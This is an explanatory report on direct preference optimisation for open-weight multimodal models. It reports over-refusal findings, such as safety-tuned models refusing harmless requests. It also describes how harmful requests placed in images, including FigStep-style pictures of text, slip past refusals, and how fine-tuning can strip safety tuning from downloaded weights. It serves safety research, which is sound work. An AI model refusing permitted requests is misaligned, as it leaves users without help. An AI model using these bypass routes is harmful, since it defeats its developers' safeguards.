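# Open-weight multimodal models and safety tuning with direct preference optimisation

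## Multimodal models, hallucination and harmful output

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read receipts and labels, interpret charts and work out where to click on a screen. Researchers also call them LMMs, MLLMs, VLMs or LVLMs. Many are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download, run and modify them. Before release, some developers add a short final round of training called direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. They want the model to describe fewer things that are not in the image and to answer fewer dangerous requests. These two problems have different causes, and much of the confusion in the evidence comes from treating them as one.

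### How a model answers a question about an image

Most multimodal models combine an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B is a typical example (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026, *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*). The encoder, already trained on images, turns patches of the image into lists of numbers. The connector (also called a projector or token sampler) converts those lists into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the tokens (words or parts of words) of the user's question. Some models instead feed image patches and text into a single network from the start, which requires more data and computing power.

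The language model cannot recover detail that the encoder loses. When Aneja and colleagues raised the limit on image tokens from 2,048 to 3,600 in a smaller version of the Phi model, its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with high-resolution screens, rose from 9.2 to 17.5.

The language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, write as

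$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the input (here the image and the question), *y* is the answer, and each of its *N* tokens depends on the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6, then "red" 0.5, then "bus" 0.9. The answer "a red bus" has probability 0.27. That number is how often the model would produce exactly this wording if the software drew tokens at the model's own odds. It is not the chance that the bus is red, and a false sentence can easily score higher than a true one. Long answers also have tiny probabilities however good they are (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each come to about 0.00003), so researchers mostly work with logarithms and compare one answer with another.

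Training sets these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the language model learns facts and habits of phrasing by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers. Microsoft's team first trained the Phi connector alone, then the whole model on 62.8 million examples, then on a further 3.2 million that included safety examples.

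Preference training needs pairs of answers to the same image and question, with one answer marked better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) published 100,788 such pairs, with their questions and images, in *SPA-VL*. DPO uses pairs like these to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

### Three faults under one name

Papers on safety often group all unwanted output together. The *SPA-VL* paper, for instance, lists "fabricating facts" with biased and harmful content. This grouping is reasonable for saying what to avoid, but it doesn't help to show whether training worked, because a model can have any one of these faults without the others.

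A hallucination is a statement that the image does not support. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) gives an ordinary, harmless example. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that researchers still use heavily, described a photograph and included a dining table, a chair and a book that were not there.

Harmful output is an answer that helps with or expresses something the developer's safety policy forbids, whether or not the answer is accurate. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who sends a picture of a bomb and asks how to make the object shown. If the model gives correct instructions, it has not hallucinated, but the instructions are dangerous because they are correct.

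Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. For some participants, the app declined to identify names or addresses in correspondence, although there is nothing improper about a blind person asking who a letter is from. For others, it read out salary information and full names from medical labels.

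The same diary study provides a fourth case. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded errors in medication doses, such as confusing 100mg with 200mg. Like the imaginary chair, this is a hallucination by definition, and it could injure the person who asked. But no safety policy forbids telling people what their medicine label says, so a test that looks for forbidden content would pass the answer. Hallucinations appeared in 22% of the answers to follow-up questions, and in 34.6% of those that involved reading text or graphics. Participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5.

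Some requests may also call for something between a plain answer and a refusal. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) showed models a picture of a written harmful instruction and asked only for a description. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the time, while GPT-5 simply answered 97% of the time. The researchers wanted a description with a warning, which they call safe completion. The best of 18 models did this in 12.9% of cases.

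### How curing one fault affects the others

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) gives the plainest demonstration that safety tuning can make a model refuse harmless questions. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a set of safety examples based on 2,000 images, and used it for SFT on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then tested the model on XSTest, a text-only mix of unsafe questions and harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. Tuning cut the share of unsafe questions the model answered from 26.5% to zero, but it also cut the share of harmless ones from 91.2% to 41.6%. The tuned model refused questions like how to kill a Python process. Its average on ordinary image-and-text benchmarks barely changed (61.4 before, 61.6 after), so a developer who checked only those would have missed the extra refusals. Mixing in 5,000 ordinary training examples brought harmless answers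 back to 80.8%, but the model then answered 6% of the unsafe questions.

A later experiment by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), reported in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, suggests what such training changes. They separate two factors that a refusal rate combines, which are how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when refusing, and how readily it refuses any request. They tested two LLaVA versions from the VLGuard project, one trained on cleaned data without the safety examples and one with the safety examples mixed in.

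| Text-only requests | Without VLGuard examples | With VLGuard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 61.8% | 87.2% |
| Harmless but risky-sounding requests refused | 20.9% | 56.8% |
| Separation score (higher is better) | 1.11 | 0.96 |

The model trained with the safety examples refused more of these requests and, if anything, was slightly worse at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. The harmless set consists of questions phrased to sound risky, so everyday users would meet fewer refusals than the table implies. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a milder effect from SFT, which increased proper refusals and, modestly, needless ones. A safety instruction in the prompt, without any training, caused more needless refusals than SFT and led Qwen3-VL to refuse 40.3% of harmless requests.

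Reducing hallucination can also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found a direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal activity that made its answers less truthful, then steered the model the opposite way. At a moderate setting, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 14.4 to 20.2, but the share of harmful AdvBench requests that the model answered rose from 0.8% to 27.9%. A weaker setting raised accuracy by only about one point, and the model answered 2.2% of the harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the effect to attention heads, small components of the network, that are involved in both hallucination and refusal. The study shows that this trade-off can occur, but it intervened directly on the internal activity of a text-only model, so DPO on a multimodal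 model may not have the same effect.

A model's hallucination score can improve without the model getting better at using the image, because answers that contain less information also contain fewer invented details. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) examines six methods applied while the model generates its answer, and argues for reporting how informative and capable the model remains alongside its hallucination rate.

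### Where hallucinations come from

The usual explanation for hallucination is that learned language patterns outweigh the image. A language model learns in pretraining that plates go with tables, so once "plate" is in the answer, "table" becomes likely whether or not the photograph contains one. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) reports results consistent with this explanation. Models reliably recognise objects that are present and deny random objects that are absent. They make mistakes about absent objects that would fit the scene, especially when the question assumes the object is there (such as asking what colour the knife is when there is no knife).

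There is also some direct evidence. *NoLan* (2026) took cases in which LLaVA hallucinated an object, tested its image encoder separately, and found that the encoder correctly identified whether the object was there. It also compared LLaVA's output probabilities with and without the image. On all three measures used, the image made less than half as much difference where the model hallucinated as where it did not. *FADE* (2026) examined the layers between the image encoder and the output. Attention, which carries information from the image tokens to the answer, pushed towards the correct answer even when the final answer was wrong, but the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then pushed against it. That analysis rests on only ten wrong answers.

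Some errors come from poor images rather than language habits. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model identified 98% of products in clear photographs and 75% in photographs with blur, poor framing or rotation. A misread dose may well have the same cause. Training a model to rely more on the image will not recover digits that the image does not show, and in that case the model should say that the label is unreadable.

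### Why refusals fail when a request includes an image

Developers usually build a multimodal model from a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text requests. Training it on images undoes some of that learning. Zong and colleagues found that, on text alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 26.5% of XSTest's unsafe questions, while Vicuna, the language model it is built on, answered 9.5%. LLaVA's training data contained at least 247 unsafe examples, but retraining without them lowered its rate only to 22.5%.

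The safeguards that remain work less well when part of a request is an image. In *MMAligner*, Zhang and colleagues gave several models 972 unsafe requests, once as text and once as text plus an image. With the image, Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate fell from 82% to 50%, and LLaVA's from 42% to under 1%. Closed models had the same weakness, with GPT-5.4-mini's rate falling from 83% to 57%. Two separate AI judges rated at least 97% of the unsafe pairs as having the same intent, so the requests had not become too vague to recognise.

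The researchers' explanation is that the refusal mechanism is intact but unsafe image requests often fail to trigger it. In each open model, they found a direction in the internal activity that separates refused text requests from safe ones, with a threshold beyond which the model refuses. In Qwen2.5-VL, about 92% of unsafe text requests passed the threshold, compared with 43% of the image versions. When the researchers artificially shifted the activity for harmless image requests past the threshold, the four open models refused 68% to 92% of them. Shifts of equal size in other directions had little effect.

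Text-only safety training carries over poorly to images. When Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA on text safety examples, it stopped answering plain harmful requests but still answered 87% of those in FigStep, which presents harmful instructions as pictures of text. When they tuned it with VLGuard's image examples, it answered none. The gap persists in newer models that reason before answering. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three of them with a safety instruction and 100 FigStep requests, and MiMo-VL-7B-RL answered 2% of the requests when they were given as text and 21% when they were given as images.

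Adding an image sometimes makes a model refuse more. In the blank-image experiments, Zhang and colleagues attached an empty white picture to text-only requests across 22 model settings. Ten settings refused more, seven refused less and five showed no clear change. Images therefore seem to have two effects: moving harmful content into the picture makes it easier for a model to miss, and the mere presence of a picture raises or lowers the general readiness to refuse, depending on the model.

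### What changes when users hold the weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Microsoft released the Phi model's weights, fine-tuning code and test logs and promised to release part of the data, so the model is open-weight but not fully open. The difference matters for safety research, since outsiders could not have found the unsafe examples in LLaVA's training set without access to it.

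A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, watch for misuse and correct mistakes later. It can't impose these measures on someone who has downloaded the weights. *MMAligner* points out that such a person can easily bypass or remove an external filter. Safety tuning changes the parameters themselves, so it is present in every copy. But anyone who has the parameters can train them further, and the developer cannot recall the copy. VLGuard tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B took less than an hour on two A100 processors, and there is no obvious reason why training to undo it should take much more compute. Further training can also weaken refusals by accident, when a user only wants the model to do a harmless new task.

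Users have little reason to remove DPO training against hallucination, since hardly anyone wants a model that describes objects that aren't in the image. They are more likely to remove training against harmful output, because some want a model that never refuses. A fair assessment of DPO on open-weight multimodal models therefore has to measure separately whether it reduces hallucination and whether it reduces harmful output. It also has to establish how much DPO weakens the model's abilities and increases needless refusals, and how much of the improvement remains once other people have the weights.

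## How open multimodal model families are built and released

DPO starts from a finished model, so its effect depends on everything the developer did beforehand, and outsiders can measure it only if the developer published what they need to do so. Salesforce's xGen-MM, also known as BLIP-3, is a useful example because its developers tested many of their choices one at a time and ended with DPO. *xGen-MM (BLIP-3)* (Xue, Shu and colleagues, August 2024) described a model with about 4 billion parameters. The September 2025 revision, retitled *BLIP-3*, added a 14-billion-parameter model, a further stage of pretraining and more fine-tuning data. Newer models have overtaken both, but most of them follow the same basic steps.

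### Choosing the parts

xGen-MM's image encoder is SigLIP, which Google had trained to match pictures with captions. Xue and colleagues froze it, meaning that training changed the connector and the language model but left the encoder as it was. They chose SigLIP after pretraining two trial models on 10 billion tokens each, one with SigLIP and one with a rival encoder, DFN. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the SigLIP version scored 50.5% and the DFN version about 42%. On OK-VQA, which depends more on general knowledge, they were nearly level. The developers of *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) later compared versions of the same two encoders in a different model and also found SigLIP better at TextVQA, by 64.7% to 59.4%.

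SigLIP turns a 384-by-384-pixel image into 729 vectors (lists of numbers). If the language model had to process all of them, a few images would take up much of the input it can handle at once. xGen-MM's connector, a perceiver resampler, therefore compresses them into 128 tokens. Each token is a weighted average of all the image vectors, with weights determined by one of 128 query vectors learned during training.

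A page of print shrunk to 384 pixels would be illegible, so the software cuts larger images into tiles, encodes each one separately, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image for context. The 2025 version allows up to 12 tiles. With the shrunken copy, that makes 13 pieces, or 9,477 vectors, which the resampler reduces to 1,664 tokens. Xue and colleagues also tried compressing all the pieces together into 128 tokens. This worked better for reading text than using a single small image, but not as well as compressing each tile separately.

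In the 2025 paper, Xue and colleagues compared the resampler with a simpler connector, a small network that converts the vectors and merges each two-by-two square of them into one. This connector would have made the model slightly better at reading text.

| Average score | Resampler (5.7 times fewer tokens) | Simple network with merging (4 times fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 63.1 | 61.7 |
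| Reading text | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| Science and mathematics | 43.4 | 41.8 |
| Hallucination tests | 62.2 | 62.7 |

The simple network passed on more tokens than the resampler, so the comparison doesn't show whether its design or the extra detail helped it read text. The developers kept the resampler, mainly because it leaves room for several images. That is reasonable for a general model, though perhaps not for one that has to read medicine labels.

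xGen-MM uses Microsoft's Phi-3-mini as its language model. Xue and colleagues started from the pretrained model, so xGen-MM inherited its knowledge, its phrasing and any tendency to refuse requests.

### Pretraining on images and text

Pretraining teaches the language model to use the tokens that come from the connector. Salesforce's previous model, BLIP-2, needed three different training objectives for this. xGen-MM has one, which is to predict the next text token:

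$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{text}} \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here *x* is a sequence of text and image tokens, and the sum covers only the text tokens. The model learns to predict text using the images that come before it, but it isn't trained to predict the images. A text token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it gave a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the total.

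The model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, some from web pages and PDFs that mix text with images and others from captioned images. Xue and colleagues used software to write part of the captions. For one dataset, they ran a text-recognition program on 200 million images and inserted the words it found. For another, they used object detectors to add the names and positions of objects in 50 million images. Labelling that many images by hand would be impractical, but if a detector reports a chair that isn't there, the training example contains a hallucination.

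Increasing the training data from 2 billion to 60 billion tokens improved results greatly, and going on to 100 billion improved them moderately. The mix of data also affected results. When Xue and colleagues replaced OBELICS, a collection of web documents, with the larger MINT-1T, the score for captioning everyday photographs rose from 109.4 to 111.4 (the scale measures similarity to human captions and can exceed 100), but accuracy on OK-VQA fell from 49.5% to 48.2%. Adding text-only examples raised OK-VQA accuracy to 49.7% but reversed some of the captioning gain.

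The 2025 version has a second round of pretraining on high-resolution images, many of them full of text. In a trial at half the full length, this raised the average score for reading text from 64.6 to 67.2, while the average score for general questions stayed at about 63.

### Fine-tuning on example answers

A pretrained model continues documents, so it needs supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to answer questions reliably. Xue and colleagues used about 1 million public examples in 2024 and 3 million in 2025, and trained on each set once. The examples cover conversation, captions, charts, documents, science and mathematics. Some are text-only, because a model trained only on image questions tends to lose some of its language ability.

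Xue and colleagues also tested what the text-only examples should contain. Replacing some of the general conversation with mathematics and code raised the score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 37.1 to 38.9. They concluded that such data helps with related tasks and has less effect on others. But the same replacement lowered the score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 84.8 to 81.4, a drop larger than any of the gains.

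The model then went through a second round of SFT, with several images per question. The pretrained model could already handle documents with many pictures, but after SFT on single images it did poorly at comparing them. The extra round raised its scores on two multi-image tests, from 52.4 to 75.1 on QBench-2 and from 42.4 to 56.7 on Mantis-Eval. Xue and colleagues mixed in some of the earlier single-image examples to preserve single-image performance, and the average score held up (64.8 before, 65.1 after). Zong and colleagues likewise added ordinary examples to VLGuard to limit needless refusals. In both cases, a short round of training on a narrow set of examples had made the model worse at tasks the examples left out.

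The 2024 team applied DPO and then a separate round of safety SFT. The paper introduces these stages after the multi-image round, but the "before" scores are those of the single-image model, so the safety-tuned model seems to have been trained from that model and not from the multi-image one. The 2025 revision describes neither stage, and the planned release includes only pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

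### What newer families do differently

Most later developers kept the combination of encoder, connector and language model, but trained more of it on more data. Alibaba's Qwen team first trained only Qwen3-VL's connector, on 67 billion tokens. It then trained the whole model, including the encoder, on about 2.1 trillion more tokens, about twenty times xGen-MM's total (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Shanghai AI Laboratory trained all parts of its InternVL3.5 models together on about 250 billion tokens (Wang, Gao and colleagues, *InternVL3.5*, 2025).

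A multimodal model can be trained without a large budget. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* reports a training cost of under $16,000. The main stage used 85 million captioned images and took 3.7 days on 128 A800 processors. The 4-billion-parameter model beat Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-VL-3B on all 27 benchmarks tested, but it contains a newer and somewhat larger language model. A version trained on the same Qwen2.5 language model as Qwen2.5-VL-3B won on 17 of the 27, so much of the apparent advantage came from the newer language model, which another developer had built.

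Several teams also changed how much each example counts in the training loss. A 4,000-token caption contributes 4,000 terms to the loss and a multiple-choice answer contributes one, so long captions can dominate it. Wang and colleagues multiply each token's loss by $1/\sqrt{N}$, where *N* is the number of tokens the model must predict in that example. The caption then carries about 63 times the weight of the one-token answer instead of 4,000 times. The Qwen team also uses a square-root rule. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one for most tasks in *Molmo2*, but give video captions a low fixed weight.

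Apertus 1.5, which a group of Swiss public institutions released in October 2026, has a different design. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how software converts each image into a series of codes before training. The language model treats the 131,072 possible codes as additional words in its vocabulary, so it needs no connector or internal image encoder. It can also learn to predict the codes, which lets it learn from pictures that have no captions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that specialised vision models are still better at perception.

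The families differ most in how they are trained after SFT. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Molmo2 have no further training, although the LLaVA developers have announced a version with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Qwen3-VL is trained with distillation (imitating stronger models) and then reinforcement learning. InternVL3.5 uses mixed preference optimisation, which includes the DPO loss, and then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and then DPO. Its 8-billion-parameter version has one more stage that trains it to follow a published charter of values.

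Preference training does not always target safety. Wang and colleagues use it mainly to improve reasoning, so readers who see "DPO" or "preference optimisation" in a model's description still have to find out what the preference pairs contained.

### What each developer released

Open-weight and fully open are two points on a scale. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) places NVIDIA's Nemotron between them because NVIDIA published much, but not all, of the training data. Most of the best-known models are near the closed end. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

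| Family | Parameters | Training after SFT | Weights released | Data and code released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xGen-MM (2024) | 4B | DPO, then safety SFT | Pretrained, instruction-tuned, and final safety-tuned model | Datasets and fine-tuning code |
| BLIP-3 (2025 revision) | 4B and 14B | None described | Pretrained and instruction-tuned | Datasets and training code promised |
| InternVL3.5 (2025) | 1B to 241B | Mixed preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning | Models of all sizes | Code |
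| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (2025) | 4B and 8B | None yet | Pretrained and instruction-tuned | Datasets and training code |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | 2B to 235B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | Versions with and without step-by-step reasoning | Training data partly in-house |
| Molmo2 (2026) | 4B, 7B and 8B | None described | Three models | Datasets and training code |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 8B and 70B | Reinforcement learning, then DPO; charter training for 8B only | A separate model for each main stage | Datasets, including preference pairs, and training code |

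Full openness still seems to come with weaker performance. Clark and colleagues report that Molmo2 outperforms earlier fully open models on video but trails the best open-weight models. They attribute the gap to a shortage of open data on long videos and limited computing power.

A family can also release all of its own work but build on a language model whose full training data is not public. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and the 4B and 8B versions of Molmo2 use Qwen3 as their language model, and xGen-MM uses Phi-3. Anyone can inspect what these teams added, but not all of the data used to train the language model, where many of the refusal habits come from. Clark and colleagues built the 7B version of Molmo2 on OLMo, a fully open language model, to show that it could be done. It averaged 59.7 on their video tests, compared with 63.1 for the 8B version.

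### What outsiders can check

Outsiders who have only a model's weights can run any test on it, compute the probability it gives to any answer, examine its internal activity and train it further. Most of the experiments on refusal in the previous section needed only the weights. But outsiders can't tell from a single set of weights which part of the training produced the behaviour they observe.

To measure the effect of one training stage, researchers need the model from immediately before and immediately after that stage. Suppose a model answers 40% of unsafe requests after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 60% after reinforcement learning and 45% after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO has cut the rate by 15 percentage points. But someone who has only the SFT model and the final one will see a rise from 40% to 45%, and may well conclude that DPO made the model less safe.

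A second reason to publish the model from just before DPO is that outside researchers need it to check how far DPO raised or lowered the probability of a particular answer. They have to compute that probability under both this model and the final one. DPO itself measures progress during training against a frozen copy of the earlier model, called the reference model.

xGen-MM falls short here in a way that is easy to miss. The model that Salesforce released as "xGen-MM-dpo" has been through both DPO and the safety SFT that followed. Comparing it with the instruction-tuned model gives the combined effect of the two. Xue and colleagues did report scores for the step in between, so readers can see what they measured, but nobody can run a new test on a model that has had only the DPO.

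Apertus 1.5 is much better suited to studying the effects of DPO. Xu and colleagues published a checkpoint of the 8B model after each training stage: pretraining, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and charter training. The 70B model had no charter training, so its final version can be used as the post-DPO checkpoint. Researchers can therefore compare either model before and after DPO on any test, including future ones. The preference pairs were probably text only, because the account of image training ends before the DPO stage. If so, the comparison would show how text-only DPO changes a model that accepts images, but not how DPO on pairs with images would change it.

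Even if two checkpoints differ only in DPO training, comparing them can't show whether the method or the data caused a change in behaviour. If a model refuses more after DPO, the cause could be DPO itself or the number of refusals among the chosen answers. A researcher could test this by running supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone and seeing whether the result is the same. This requires the preference pairs and the training code, both of which Xu and colleagues released.

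Outsiders with access to the training data can look directly for causes of a model's behaviour. They can search for unsafe examples, as Zong and colleagues did with LLaVA's data, or for questions that also appear in the tests. They can also check a developer's description of the data. Clark and colleagues state that they built Molmo2's data without distilling from proprietary models. Yet for one set of 140,000 questions about videos, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a proprietary language model, drafted the answers from written captions, and human annotators then accepted or corrected them. Claude never saw the videos, so the statement holds for vision, but the answers may still carry some of Claude's wording and, with it, habits of caution.

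### The strongest open models and their licences

Among open-weight models that accept images, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, probably has the strongest general ability at the end of 2026. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, lists it in its catalogue *AI Models with Vision* as an open-weight successor to Kimi K3 that accepts images and video. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

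A model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it handles images. Roboflow (2026), a company that makes computer-vision software, tested 73 models on practical image tasks in November. Kimi K3 came 53rd with 56.0% and did worst at counting, while Google's closed Gemini 4 Neon came first with 91.0%. The newer K3.1 Pro may do better, but developers who want an open model for images should test it on images before relying on an overall ranking.

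Licences vary, but Apertus 1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 both use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including for profit. The largest open version of Qwen3.5 accepts images and has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for any one token. NVIDIA (2026) began hosting it in February 2026. The Qwen3.5 family also includes models with under 1 billion parameters, which are far more practical for experiments.

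Moonshot AI sets its own licence terms. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recalls that the licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, added one condition to the permissive MIT licence. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Kimi K3 has a separate licence, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026), although Roboflow still lists the model under "Modified MIT". Moonshot's text is the better guide for anyone planning a commercial product.

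Some developers try to keep a little influence over how their models are used after release. To download Apertus 1.5, users have to accept an acceptable-use policy, and the developers can then send them updates. This could help a well-meaning company learn that a safety problem has been fixed. It won't do much to stop someone who wants to remove the safety tuning, because that person can accept the policy anyway or get a copy of the model from someone who did.

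Model size is often a bigger obstacle to safety-tuning research than the licence. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Very few university groups can run a model that large, let alone train it repeatedly with different preference pairs. Comparing several versions of DPO is much easier on models with a few billion parameters, but the results may not carry over to the largest open models.

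## Choosing the tests before tuning starts

The best time to choose the tests for comparing a model before and after DPO is before anyone makes preference data. The developer can then keep the test images out of the training set, and won't be tempted to pick tests that make the result look good. All the common tests have flaws, some of which let a score improve when the model has only become terser or more likely to say "no" or refuse.

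### Yes-or-no questions about objects

POPE, a standard hallucination test, checks whether a model can tell if a named object is in a picture. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the model answers six questions about each of 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection where annotators marked 80 kinds of object. Three questions are about objects in the photograph and three are about objects that are not. The random version chooses the absent objects at random, the popular version chooses those most common in the collection, and the adversarial version chooses those that most often appear alongside what is in the photograph, such as a fork when there is a plate.

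The main score is F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of present objects to which it answers "yes":

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Many of POPE's official answers are wrong. Two people relabelled all 500 photographs for *RePOPE*. Of the official "yes" answers, they found 9.3% wrong, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and another 13.8% too ambiguous to call. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% too ambiguous. That leaves about 85% of the questions sound. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked a sample separately in *Measuring the Measurers* and found 84% sound. Correcting the labels moved InternVL2.5-26B from first place to tenth among 17 models. DPO often changes a POPE score by less than one point, which is too small a difference to trust when so many labels are wrong or ambiguous.

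Recent models also score close to the maximum on POPE's questions about absent objects. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a huge web collection for photographs that lead models to report an object that isn't there. They built a harder test, DASH-B, from the photographs that caused this error in both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. Three other open models correctly answered "no" 96.0% of the time on POPE and 48.6% of the time on DASH-B. Because DASH-B uses photographs selected for being misleading, it overstates how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, but it leaves room to detect an improvement.

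Many of the answers still marked wrong on POPE are correct or ambiguous. Augustin and colleagues examined 137 cases in which PaliGemma, a small Google model, was marked wrong for reporting an absent object. The object was present in 25.5% of them, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. After they trained PaliGemma on misleading photographs, its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B but fell from 87.2% to 86.4% on POPE, so a developer who looked only at POPE would have rejected the better model.

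Yes-or-no tests also fail to separate what a model sees from how readily it says "yes". Yan and colleagues rewrote POPE's questions in negative form, so that each correct answer flipped. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, no better than guessing, and it answered "yes" only 2% of the time. Negative questions are harder to parse, which probably explains part of the drop. But models' scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.36, so a ranking based on one is a poor guide to a ranking based on the other.

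Preference training can change this tendency. *RePOPE* includes InternVL2.5-26B with and without mixed preference optimisation, which includes the DPO loss. On the original labels, F1 fell only from 90.1 to 88.8, but the average number of false "yes" answers to 1,500 questions about absent objects rose from 217 to 311. The trained model also recognised more of the objects that were present, which offset most of the effect on F1. Reporting how often the model answers "yes" takes no extra effort and would have revealed the problem.

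AMBER (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has questions about attributes and physical contact as well as objects. The correct answer to every question about whether an object exists is "no", so a model that always says "no" gets full marks on that part. HallusionBench consists of yes-or-no question pairs written by experts. According to *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026), it covers visual reasoning and language biases more broadly. A model can fail it by reasoning badly about a picture it saw correctly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model invented content.

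### Counting invented objects in descriptions

People more often ask for a description than for a yes or no. The standard measure here is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

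AMBER adds coverage, the share of an image's annotated objects that the description mentions. If annotators marked 12 objects in a photograph of a kitchen, and a caption names 8 objects, 2 of which are not in the photograph, the caption's object-level CHAIR is 2/8, or 25%, and its coverage is 6/12, or 50%. A shorter caption that names only 4 objects, all real, gets a perfect CHAIR score of 0%, but its coverage is only 4/12, or 33%.

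The score's accuracy depends on the annotations. If the annotators missed one of the two "absent" objects, the first caption's true rate is 12.5%. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that most label errors in Pascal VOC, another photograph collection, are objects that nobody marked, many of them small. Rohrbach and colleagues reduced the problem in MSCOCO by also accepting any object mentioned in people's own captions of the image. Using only the annotations or only the captions made the measured hallucination rate too high.

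CHAIR also covers only MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object, so it misses an invented lamp, a wrong colour or a misread dose on a medicine label. AMBER covers 337 kinds of object in 1,004 images, but it finds them by picking out nouns in the model's response, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this causes mistakes. It may count the colour "orange" as a fruit, or the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucinated object.

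Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with several versions trained on different preference data. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Model | AMBER coverage | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned | AMBER yes/no F1 | POPE F1 |
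|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8 | 35.1 | 7.6 | 74.5 | 86.1 |
| HA-DPO | 49.7 | 29.9 | 6.4 | 78.2 | 86.9 |
| CLIP-DPO | 47.8 | 16.6 | 3.7 | 82.9 | 85.8 |
| SeVa | 53.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 | 84.1 | 86.8 |
| BPO | 58.8 | 33.5 | 5.0 | 84.5 | 83.1 |

HA-DPO and CLIP-DPO both traded coverage for accuracy. CLIP-DPO got much more for what it gave up, cutting the share of descriptions with an invented object by more than half for 4 points of coverage. POPE would have hidden this completely, since CLIP-DPO's score there is slightly lower than the original model's. (Fu and colleagues took the CLIP-DPO figures from another paper, so the test settings may have differed.)

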